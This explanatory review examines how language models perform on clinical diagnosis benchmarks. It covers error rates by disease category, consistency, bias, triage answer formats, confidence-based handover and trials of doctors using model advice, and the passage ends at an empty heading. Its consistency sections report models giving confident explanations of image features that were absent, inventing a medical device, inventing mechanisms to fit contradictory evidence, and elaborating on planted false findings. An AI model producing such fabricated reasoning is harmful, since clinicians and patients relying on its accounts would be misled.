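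An answer key like this would have credited the call to the neurosurgeon in RealICU, and it could record that mannitol was dangerous for that patient without penalising advice to avoid too much oxygen for another patient. But experts would have to make about 117,000 ratings to label RealICU's 930 windows this way, with three ratings for each of 42 actions per window.

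## Which disease categories are hardest, and why

A single score for a whole test, such as MAP's 78.1% on diagnosis in IPDS, doesn't show how results differ between diseases. Chen and colleagues broke the diagnosis errors down by category. The highest error rates were 35.45% for infectious and parasitic diseases, 35.36% for symptoms and abnormal findings without a definite diagnosis (category D1) and 34.30% for skin diseases. These rates are too close together to rank the three categories. The lowest rate they give is 14.09%, but their chart covers only ten of the 17 categories, so some of the other seven may be easier.

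The models compared with MAP were weak in other disease categories. Those not trained on IPDS scored below about 42% accuracy on mental and respiratory disorders. On mental disorders, HuatuoGPT2-13B scored 38.46%, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B scored 58.64% and MAP scored 79.86%.

The low scores on mental disorders may rest on very few patients. Scores of 42.31%, 38.46% and 23.08% (the last from an experiment described below) exactly match 11, 10 and 6 correct answers out of 26. With 26 patients, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. No whole number of correct answers out of 26 gives MAP's 79.86%, so that score must have been calculated differently.

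### What the error rate counts

Chen and colleagues call their measure the Disease-Specific Misdiagnosis Rate (DSMR):

$$\text{DSMR}=\frac{n_{\text{misd}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\times 100\%$$

The paper defines this metric in two conflicting ways. One sentence describes it as the number of false positives divided by the number of patients who have the disease. In the next, $n_{\text{misd}}$ includes both false positives and missed cases, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is "the number of diagnoses".

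Suppose 100 patients in a test have an infection. A model diagnoses an infectious disease in 90 patients and is right about 75 of them, so it misses 25 infections and wrongly labels 15 other patients. Its error rate is 25% among patients who have an infection, but about 17% among patients it diagnosed with one.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients the model missed | 25 / 100 | 25% |
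| False positives, per infected patient | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Both kinds of error, per infected patient | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Both kinds of error, per infected patient or "infection" answer | 40 / 190 | 21% |

Only the 25% figure is the share of infected patients the model misdiagnosed, and neither published definition produces it. Any rate that includes false positives can also make a disease category look hard because the model diagnoses it too often.

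MAP's overall accuracy helps rule out one definition of the error rate. If each patient has one correct category and the model's answer counts once, MAP got 219 of the 1,000 patients wrong, and each mistake is a missed case in one category and a false positive in another. That makes 438 errors, or an average of 43.8% across all patients, but the highest published rate for any category is 35.45%. Assuming the published rates describe MAP, Chen and colleagues therefore can't have counted both kinds of error per patient. The definitions that give 15% and 21% in the example would both average 21.9% for MAP, which fits the published range. The 35.45% for infections is therefore probably not the share of infected patients whom MAP misdiagnosed.

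### Categories that overlap

The international disease codes group most illnesses by organ, but they group many infections by cause and put unexplained symptoms in a separate chapter. Some diseases fit both groupings, such as pneumonia, which is both a lung disease and an infection. In IPDS, the two categories that cut across organs have the highest error rates.

The earlier examples of severe pneumonia, sepsis and the near-duplicates D1 and D2 suggest that ambiguous labels cause some of these errors. The most experienced of the three clinicians also struggled with these two categories. Doctors and small language models have different weaknesses, so when both fail on the same categories, the labels are a likely reason. But the clinicians saw only 100 cases, or about six per category, so their results are weak evidence.

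Infections can also be hard for language models to diagnose even when the correct diagnosis is well defined. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1-70B and gpt-oss-120b, on records of first visits to four Nigerian hospitals. The models had to say whether each patient had a viral illness, and their answers were checked against laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. They did no better than guessing. Two simple statistical models trained on the same kind of records were right 79% and 81% of the time, and relied most on vital signs. The clinicians' first suspicion was right in 54.8% of cases, though recording it was optional and they could name only one illness.

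The record therefore contained the information, but the language models didn't use it. The statistical models may have done better partly because they learned how Luebbert and colleagues assembled the groups, since half of the "non-viral" patients were malaria patients the researchers had deliberately added. But the language models did worse than the weaker of the two statistical models even when the prompt included that model's predictions.

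### Evidence that never reaches the model

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the input and measured how much accuracy dropped.

| Input removed | Patients | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | Mental disorders | 23.08% | 79.86% |
| Radiology report | Digestive disease | 47.50% | 78.53% |
| Demographic details | All | 46.60% | 52.40% |

For mental disorders, the article's main text gives 78.10% instead of 79.86%, probably by mistake, because 78.10% is MAP's accuracy on all patients. The 52.40% in the last row doesn't match the 78.1% that MAP scores with all its inputs, and may come from a different model.

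The fall from about 79% to 23% happened because a chest scan doesn't show depression or alcohol dependence, which leaves the history as almost the only evidence. That history comes from the discharge summary, which may say that the patient has schizophrenia. In that case, the test measures whether the model can read somebody else's diagnosis. When Chen and colleagues built IPDS, they also deleted any history unrelated to the scan. This could have removed the lines a model needs to recognise a mental disorder, and may be one reason the other models did so badly.

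Accuracy also varies widely among mental disorders. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, models were most accurate on common conditions such as bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, recurrent depression and alcohol-related disorders. The lowest-scoring diagnoses included a single manic episode, though there were few such cases. A first manic episode can look just like bipolar disorder on the day of admission, and only the patient's history shows whether there were earlier episodes.

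The high error rate for skin disease seems to come mostly from a similar cause. The IPDS inputs include no photograph or examination of the skin, so a model has to infer the disease from a scan report and whatever the history mentions. Models do better when the case describes the skin. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), which tests a team of agents across 20 specialties, the system's diagnosis belonged to the correct specialty in 83.0% of dermatology cases, compared with 70.4% of all cases.

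Hospital data also include few patients whose main problem is a skin or psychiatric condition. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* covers 539 patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, of whom only two were dermatology cases and two were psychiatric cases. Even a good study of ordinary wards can therefore provide little evidence about either category.

In a real hospital, a model may have to ask for the missing evidence. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each in two forms. In one, the model received the complete case, and in the other it started with one sentence about the patient and could ask questions or request tests up to 50 times. Every model was less accurate when it had to collect the evidence itself. When the right questions had been asked, the weaker models came much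 closer to the strongest in accuracy. The study left out patients who could not speak, such as those on a ventilator, so the problem is probably worse in intensive care.

### Liver, pancreas and bile duct disease

Chen and colleagues blame some of the low scores on illnesses that involve several organs. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test this more directly with *ClinBench-HPB*, a benchmark on diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, the group that includes Ruth's illness. It has 3,535 multiple-choice questions and 337 real cases: 120 from medical journals, 167 from websites where doctors share cases and 50 from a hospital's records. Each case includes the patient's history, test results and scan findings, and the model has to list all the diagnoses.

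The benchmark has two scores for cases. Disease-level recall is the share of all recorded diagnoses that the model found. Patient-level recall is the share of patients for whom it found every diagnosis. The table gives both as percentages for six of the 26 models.

| | Multiple choice | Each diagnosis: journal | Website | Hospital | Every diagnosis: journal | Website | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
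| GPT-4o | 72 | 44 | 72 | 60 | 32 | 38 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 77 | 64 | 81 | 64 | 56 | 54 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 60 | 81 | 71 | 50 | 50 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 77 | 48 | 83 | 74 | 33 | 55 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81 | 48 | 81 | 67 | 36 | 51 | 10 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 77 | 47 | 61 | 51 | 37 | 26 | 6 |

Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that commercial models fail at real diagnosis in this field. The best result on the hospital cases was 22%, about 11 of 50 patients, although DeepSeek-V3 answered 77% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

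Much of this collapse comes from the length of the lists. Journal cases have 1.46 diagnoses on average, website cases 3.68 and hospital cases 7.86, including other illnesses such as high blood pressure. DeepSeek-V3 found 74% of the individual diagnoses in the hospital cases. If it had the same chance of finding each one independently, it would find all eight in a typical patient with probability

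$$0.74^{8}\approx 0.09$$

so 22% is better than its disease-level score would predict. Suppose Ruth's list has pancreatitis, a stone in the bile duct, an infected duct, sepsis and high blood pressure. A model that names everything except the high blood pressure scores zero for her at the patient level.

Most models found a larger share of the diagnoses in the hospital cases than in the journal cases, which are shorter but more unusual. The hospital diagnoses may have been easier to find because some radiology reports already named the disease. Neither score penalises wrong answers, so a model that lists many possible diagnoses has an advantage.

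On the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 did well on gallstones, cirrhosis and liver cysts, which have distinctive scan findings. In one case it called an acutely inflamed gallbladder chronic because it overlooked how recently the illness had started. In another it copied the radiologist's description of the lungs without concluding that the patient had pneumonia. It also missed a failing liver that the blood tests pointed to. Each time, the model had the relevant findings but misinterpreted them.

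Further medical training didn't help. The medically trained HuatuoGPT-o1-70B found 51% of the diagnoses in the hospital cases, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B found 67%.

*ClinBench-HPB* can't show whether this group of diseases is harder than others, because it tests no other group. Its multiple-choice questions are also less like an exam than they sound, because an LLM wrote 1,362 of the 1,535 English ones. The gap between exams and cases also exists elsewhere. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, cites a test in a simulated hospital record system on which the leading models completed only 69.67% of the tasks.

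### Rare diseases

One would expect rare diseases to be harder than common ones, because models' training data contains less about them. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) tested this with MedR-Bench, a set of 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases from published case reports across 13 body systems. Of these 1,453 cases, 656 involve a rare disease, and the paper emphasises the comparison between rare-disease cases and the rest.

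The reported scores cover all cases together and rare diseases alone. Subtracting the rare cases from the total gives approximate scores for the other cases, which makes the comparison with rare diseases clearer.

| | Diagnosis, all results given: rare | Other | Diagnosis after one round of test requests: rare | Other | Treatment: rare | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 88% | 71% | 73% | 27% | 32% |
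| o3-mini | 86% | 82% | 64% | 66% | 23% | 29% |
| Baichuan-M1 (14B, medical) | 88% | 80% | 67% | 66% | 30% | 31% |

Missing evidence lowered the models' scores far more than rarity did. When given all the test results, the models did slightly better on rare diseases. When DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had to choose the tests themselves, their scores fell by about 15 to 20 points, whether the disease was rare or not. They then scored only about two points lower on rare diseases than on others. When choosing tests, the best model requested only 44% of those that the patients' own doctors had done.

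The drop in treatment scores may be real, but only 165 treatment cases involved rare diseases, and DeepSeek-R1's true score on them could be anywhere from 20% to 34%. The answers were graded by GPT-4o, which agreed with human checkers on only 84% of a sample of treatment plans, compared with 96% for diagnoses.

MedR-Bench may understate the effect of rarity on model accuracy. Journals publish case reports because something about the patient is unusual, so even the cases not classed as rare diseases are unlikely to be ordinary. Published reports of rare diseases also tend to include the finding that revealed the diagnosis.

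In other studies, accuracy on rare diseases varies with how much evidence the model gets. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, wrote one short vignette for each of 40 rare diseases, using typical symptoms from a national registry. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of the 40 correctly (90%). Senior orthopaedic doctors working alone averaged 59%, and mid-career ones averaged 42%. In *DxDirector*, models had to manage the whole diagnostic process for 22,901 cases of 4,597 rare diseases. The best model, DxDirector-7B, was right 36% of the time, compared with 33% for o3-mini and 32% for DeepSeek-R1.

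In the MedR-Bench table, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini diagnosed 91% and 86% of rare diseases when given all the results. The cases differ, so the gap of more than 50 points can't all be attributed to having to gather the evidence. But the models clearly know a great deal about rare diseases, so rarity alone doesn't make them fail.

### Which difficulties recur

Each of these studies uses different categories, but their rankings can be roughly compared. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) introduces ClinMM-Bench, which scores diagnosis by specialty, with a perfect score of 1.

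| Test | Easiest categories | Hardest categories |
|---|---|---|
| IPDS, MAP's error rates | Not clear | Infections, unexplained symptoms, skin |
| IPDS, other models' accuracy | Not clear | Mental, respiratory |
| ClinMM-Bench | Neurology (0.95), ophthalmology (0.93) | Radiology (0.65), internal medicine (0.67) |
| *MeDxAgent*, correct specialty | Ophthalmology (87%), obstetrics and gynaecology (84%), neurology (84%) | Not clear |
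| Thessaloniki, choice of clinic | Ophthalmology, paediatrics, ear, nose and throat | Orthopaedics, shock room, fast track |

Models score near their highest on eye disease in every test that includes it. Its symptoms are distinctive, and few other specialties treat them. Models do poorly on internal medicine in ClinMM-Bench, and in Thessaloniki, Nedos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.65 on it, compared with 0.87 on ophthalmology. Internal medicine takes patients whose symptoms could come from many organs. Most specialty errors in *MeDxAgent* also confused neighbouring fields. The ranking in ClinMM-Bench is uncertain, since the score for internal medicine could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.85, but the same pattern appears in three quite different tests.

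*CP-Env* (2025) tested nine models across 24 hospital departments. The models were much better at locating the problem in the body than at identifying the exact disease. They also did poorly on vague symptoms such as fever and tiredness, apparently because patients couldn't supply the decisive fact without being examined.

Other difficulties come from how individual benchmarks define their categories. The orthopaedics score in Thessaloniki reflects a department that the hospital doesn't have. Radiology is the hardest specialty in ClinMM-Bench, but it is a way of examining patients rather than a group of diseases. In IPDS, the boundary between D1 and D2 is a coding rule, and the result for skin disease probably reflects the missing examination. The ambiguous label in IPDS explains only part of the difficulty with infections, because models also failed on them in Nigeria, where laboratory tests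 had confirmed the answers.

It is less clear whether respiratory disease is hard for language models. Models not trained on IPDS may have scored lower on it because the category overlaps with infections. However, DeepSeek-V3 also missed a pneumonia diagnosis in *ClinBench-HPB*, where the label was clear, though one missed case is too little to settle the question.

Broad categories also hide the difficulty that *CP-Env* describes. A model that reads Ruth's file on the second morning would probably recognise a digestive disease, and that answer would be correct under IPDS. Her doctors had to notice that her condition had changed from an inflamed pancreas to an infected bile duct, both of which are digestive diseases.

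## Whether the same patient gets the same answer

Suppose two doctors paste Ruth's ten o'clock record into the same model. One gets "pancreatitis". The other, who listed the blood results before the history, gets "inflamed gallbladder". An accuracy score doesn't measure this disagreement. A model that is 80% accurate may get the same 80 of 100 patients right every time, so a hospital can learn which patients not to use it for. Another model with the same score may get each patient right on four tries out of five, and nobody can tell in advance which try will be wrong.

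A reliable model gives the same answer when someone repeats the run, rewords the case or changes a medically irrelevant detail, and it indicates when that answer is uncertain. Researchers test consistency by keeping the medical facts the same and changing something else. When Hager and colleagues changed only the order of the test results, Llama 2 models changed their diagnoses. Newer models also give inconsistent answers, but some changes to the input affect them much more than others.

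### Reordered options and swapped pictures

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a stress test of frontier models on exam questions with medical images. Topol (2026), one of the researchers, summed up the result as "They're not ready." The numbers here come from the preprint. For one experiment, the team chose questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that require the image, on which random guessing would score 20%.

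| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and original options | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| Picture, options reordered | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Picture, four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| No picture, original options | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| No picture, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| No picture, four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 17.1% |

When the picture was included, reordering the options did not lower the models' scores. Without it, the models should have scored about 20%, but they got more than a third of the questions right. That advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options, so the models had probably found clues in them. The same replacement raised the scores with the picture above 90%. Much of the difficulty of an exam question therefore lies in its wrong options, whereas Ruth's doctors had no options to choose from.

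In another experiment, the team replaced the picture with one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised links between pictures and answers instead of interpreting the pictures, though some of the replacement pictures may have been harder to read. They also found correct answers whose explanations described features that weren't in the picture, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

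### Familiar cases with one decisive detail

A model can also be too consistent, giving its usual answer to a case that differs in an important way. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions to provoke this error. Each resembles an ordinary exam case but includes a detail that should change the answer. One describes a patient who takes blood thinners, which would normally raise suspicion of a brain bleed, but who has no brain. In 53 of the questions, the options include asking for more information.

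Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored between 48% and 52%. When a question involved measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 proposed a special forehead cuff that doesn't exist.

Cases about patients without a brain are not a hospital's main concern, and the models tested date from 2024. The questions about asking for more information are closer to ordinary practice, since Ruth's physician also had to decide whether to act or wait for a result. *MedEinst* (2026) examines the same kind of fixation in newer models and finds three types of failure. Some models never mention the decisive evidence, some mention it but still choose the likeliest disease, and some, such as GPT-5, invent a mechanism to make the contradictory evidence fit.

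### Race, sex and a reassuring relative

To test for bias, researchers copy a case, change the patient's race or sex and compare the answers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer service sent only 48% of clear emergencies to an emergency department. The test used 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms.

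Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out differences that would matter to patients. In borderline cases, reassurance from relatives multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7 (uncertainty range 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. If 10% of recommendations would otherwise have changed, this effect would raise that to about 57% (range 29% to 80%).

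*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two other models on all 16 versions of two of these emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers were especially variable when a relative played down the symptoms. A model that recommended emergency care 44% of the time regardless of the version could also produce a split like 7 of 16, so separating the effect of a patient's race from chance requires many runs of each version.

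Real records raise a further difficulty that these written cases do not, because some demographic details are medically relevant. Accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues removed the demographic details from the Boston records, so the answers depended on them. The model may have used them for sound medical reasons, as when a patient's sex rules out a disease, or it may have reproduced habits of the hospital that it should not copy. To find out, researchers would have to change one detail at a time in each record and have clinicians decide which changes should affect the answer.

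### Letters or sentences

The ChatGPT Health test required the service to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now), and did not let it ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this format caused some of the errors. They wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model with the letter choices and 25 times with free-text answers. When choosing a letter, GPT-5.2 correctly chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

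The result reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models on the original 60 cases. The models were right 81.8% of the time with the original prompt and 78.7% when they answered a patient-style message in free text. Adding the four letters to the patient-style message raised that to 84.4%. On the four unambiguous emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% in free text.

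That 50% is misleading. In every one of those answers, the model told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders had to record as C (within 24 to 48 hours). About 60% of the free-text answers also depended on something the patient was to check or report, such as a blood pressure reading, and patients can't report back in a single-message test.

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internals of three small open-weight models to find the source of the format effect. They tested each model on the same 60 cases with and without the four letters at the end. Adding the letters lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised that of Gemma 3 12B from 71.7% to 81.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did slightly better with the letters, but the difference could be due to chance.

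The smallest model's errors came partly from how letters were assigned to the recommendations. In 14 cases it answered correctly in free text but not when it had to choose a letter. Nearly all of these patients needed to see a doctor within 48 hours, but the model chose B, a visit in the next few weeks. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, its accuracy rose to 69.8%. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes a common remedy for sensitivity to option order, which is to ask the question several times with the options shuffled and take the majority answer.

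The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal numbers whether each case was an emergency. Given one emergency and one other case, the classifier ranked them correctly 95% to 100% of the time when it used numbers from while the model was reading the case. When the model had to answer, this fell to about 84% to 87% for the Gemma models answering with letters, and to chance for Qwen. Fraile Navarro and colleagues infer that the models had encoded the urgency and that the problem arose in turning it into an answer.

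This is weaker evidence for the format argument than it first looks. A model reads from left to right, so answer letters that come after the case can't affect its internal state while it reads the case, and the two formats would largely match at that stage anyway. The signal also faded before free-text answers, but the recommendation in those answers may come several sentences in. A classifier can detect information in the model's internal state even if the model doesn't use it. When the researchers altered the internal features linked to the format, at most two of the 60 answers changed.

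The answer format is a good reason to distrust the 52% failure rate as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real patients. But a model whose advice changes with the answer format has still failed a reliability test. A hospital would need to test a model with the exact prompt and answer format it plans to use.

### False details in the notes

Hospital records contain mistakes, and doctors copy them from one note to the next. Suppose Ruth's file wrongly says that a surgeon removed her gallbladder in 2019, but her ultrasound shows a gallbladder with stones in it. A careful reader would notice the contradiction. To test models on such errors, researchers plant a false detail in a case and check whether the model flags it or relies on it.

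Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite two tests in which researchers planted false details. In one, the details included laboratory values, physical signs and diagnoses that don't exist. Models accepted and elaborated on them in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and on what the researchers did to prevent it. In the other, average accuracy on 10,932 questions fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the researchers added a plausible falsehood. Models were most easily misled when the falsehood was written in confident clinical prose, as a real error in a hospital note would be.

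The 50% to 82% range overstates the harm to decisions, because a model can repeat an invented sign and still recommend the right treatment. The fall in accuracy is more worrying because it reflects wrong answers. Neither figure has a matching score for doctors on the same altered cases.

Some tests deliberately search for failures. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, one AI system takes a case that a model handled correctly and rewrites it until the model breaks a rule it had followed, such as to refer the patient to an emergency department. The changes include adding distracting stories and physiologically impossible details. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the resulting failure rate is weak evidence of how often the model would fail on ordinary records, which are not rewritten to cause mistakes.

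### Predicting a complication after a brain haemorrhage

The best evidence on real patients comes from a Turkish hospital. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) studied 216 consecutive intensive care patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. Between days 3 and 14, such patients can develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply. GPT-5.5 Thinking and two specialists estimated each patient's risk from the data available on day 1, then again after adding data from day 3 and from day 5. A separate panel judged that 60 patients had developed the complication and 141 had not, and left out 15 unclear cases.

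The table gives the chance that each assessor assigned a higher risk to a patient who developed the complication than to one who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Data up to | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.712 |
| Day 3 | 0.709 | 0.728 | 0.725 |
| Day 5 | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.738 |

The model met the researchers' standard for matching the specialists, which allowed it to score up to 0.10 lower, a generous margin when everyone scored between 0.70 and 0.77. The specialists had to choose one of four risk bands, while the model could give any percentage. When the researchers put the model's answers into the same four bands, it no longer met the standard on day 1. A simple score for brain swelling on the first scan, which a radiologist can work out in minutes, reached 0.716, so the model and the specialists did barely better.

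The model gave false reassurance less often than the specialists. On day 5 it rated 2 of the 60 patients who developed the complication as low risk, compared with 9 and 10 for the specialists. This was because it gave fewer low-risk ratings overall, in 22% of all assessments compared with about 40% for the specialists.

Ay and colleagues also repeated the runs for 20 of the patients, three times at each stage. The risk category hardly changed (kappa 0.887), and the estimated risk varied by an average of only 3.9 percentage points. But repeating runs can't show whether an answer is right. Kim and colleagues ran each of their trick questions 15 times. On the 20 questions that most of their physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 runs on nine questions and wrong in at least 11 runs on eight. A rule that flagged only unstable answers would have flagged the other three questions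 and missed those eight.

Answers that stay the same over three days could also change after an update. Ay and colleagues used the ChatGPT website, which showed the model's name but no version number. Yamin and colleagues found that when nobody specifies how much weight to give a missed emergency, the weight varies between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. An update could therefore change which patients are sent to an emergency department, even if their conditions are the same.

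### Handing unsure cases to a clinician

If a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, a hospital could let it handle the confident cases and pass the others to a clinician. The number of errors that remain is

$$E = n_{\text{kept}}\,e_{\text{kept}} + n_{\text{handed over}}\,e_{\text{clinician}}$$

where each $n$ is a number of patients and each $e$ an error rate. Suppose two models each get 25 of 100 patients wrong and hand over the 40 cases they are least confident about. Clinicians get 20% of cases wrong.

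| | Confidence tracks errors | Confidence is unrelated to errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors in the 60 cases it keeps | 5 | 15 |
| Clinicians' errors in the 40 cases handed over | 8 | 8 |
| **Total errors** | **13** | **23** |

Clinicians working alone would make 20 errors. Having the model hand some cases to clinicians leads to fewer errors than that if its confidence tracks its errors, and more if it doesn't, although clinicians do 40% of the work either way. The cases handed over would probably be harder than average. If clinicians got 30% of them wrong, the total for the model whose confidence tracks its errors would rise to 17, still below 20.

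In the brain haemorrhage study, GPT-5.5 Thinking was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its average confidence was 73.0% to 73.1% for wrong predictions and 74.0% to 74.6% for right ones. Predictions with confidence of 75% or more were wrong less often than the others, but about a quarter of them were still wrong. Confidence was also much less repeatable than the risk estimate, scoring 0.527 compared with 0.968 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs.

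Confidence was more useful in Sivanathan and colleagues' study of an autonomous primary care system. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 cases that passed its confidence threshold and in 87.0% of those that didn't, so disagreement was over three times as common below the threshold. But the researchers had excluded patients with several problems or a very uncertain diagnosis, the ones a hospital would most want the system to pass to a clinician.

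Models handle missing information particularly badly. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the patient's history to 20% of its full length, the share of cases that a model flagged as too incomplete to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. A system that relied on these flags would still have handled most of the patients whose histories had been cut.

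For the brain haemorrhage patients, the risk estimate would be a better basis than the stated confidence for deciding which cases to hand over. It was reasonably well calibrated, though it tended to overestimate risk slightly by day 5, and it hardly changed between runs. A ward could ask a specialist to review everyone above a chosen risk. However, at the cut-offs that best separated patients who developed the complication from those who did not (a risk of 32% or 35%), 13% to 18% of patients below the cut-off still developed it, so staff would have to keep watching them too.

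## What happens when clinicians use the model's advice

Doctors using a model can perform differently from how either would alone, because the doctors compare its advice with their working diagnosis and then keep or change that diagnosis. If the two agree, the advice changes nothing. It helps when it leads a doctor to replace a wrong diagnosis with a right one, and harms when it leads a doctor to do the reverse.

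Suppose that in every 100 cases there are $x$ in which only the model would be right and $y$ in which only the doctor would be. If doctors accept the model's answer in a share $u$ of the first group and a share $v$ of the second, the number of right answers changes by

$$\Delta = xu - yv$$

A better model raises $x$ and lowers $y$, but $u$ and $v$ depend on the doctors and on how the advice reaches them.

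### Small average gains

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

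A later trial by the same group tested decisions about managing patients. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews this research, reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. Physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 such studies with 498 physicians. They estimated the benefit at 0.20 (uncertainty range 0.12 to 0.29) in Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average scores of doctors with and without a model, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), their 2026 update covers 42 studies and puts the benefit at 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27). At 0.22, the average doctor with a model would outscore about 59% of doctors without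 one, compared with 50% if there were no benefit.

The estimate barely changed when the number of studies nearly tripled, so a modest average gain on test cases is fairly well established. But most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated conditions, and the gain varied greatly by specialty and model. *AI Consilium* also cites a separate meta-analysis that warns of publication bias. If researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials, the true average gain is smaller.

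### Correct advice that doctors ignore

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recorded answers before and after the advice, which allows rough estimates of $u$ and $v$. The trial gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France, who could name up to three diagnoses per case. Participants in the AI group answered once, read a suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer.

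| | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group, before the suggestion | 25.4% |
| AI group, after the suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

Comparing the two groups of doctors gives a fairer estimate of the benefit, about 20 points. The 32-point rise within the AI group probably overstates it, because that group started 12 points behind the other. Its doctors may have been weaker by chance, or they may have put less effort into a first answer they knew they could revise.

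GPT-5 was right in 178 cases that the doctors had first got wrong, and the doctors corrected only 85 of them (48%). They abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 1 of 69 cases, but this probably understates how often they gave way to wrong advice. The 69 cases are about a quarter of the AI group's answers, so they seem to include every answer that was right at first, even where GPT-5 was right too.

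The doctors without AI also had no reference sources, unlike those in the 2024 trial, so part of the 20-point difference may come from having any help at all. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the comparison group had conventional reference sources and scored 75%. Doctors working with an AI in two different ways scored 85% and 82%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

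Less experienced doctors may gain more from a model's advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which covers stroke, the share of correct treatment decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6% among non-specialists and from 66.7% to 83.3% among junior specialists. Experts gained little, probably because they already did well. But when Li and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions to orthopaedic doctors working on rare diseases, senior doctors improved almost as much (58.7% to 83.3%) as mid-career ones (42.2% to 68.8%). Those doctors saw the same 40 cases twice, with no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from the second look.

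### Wrong advice that doctors follow

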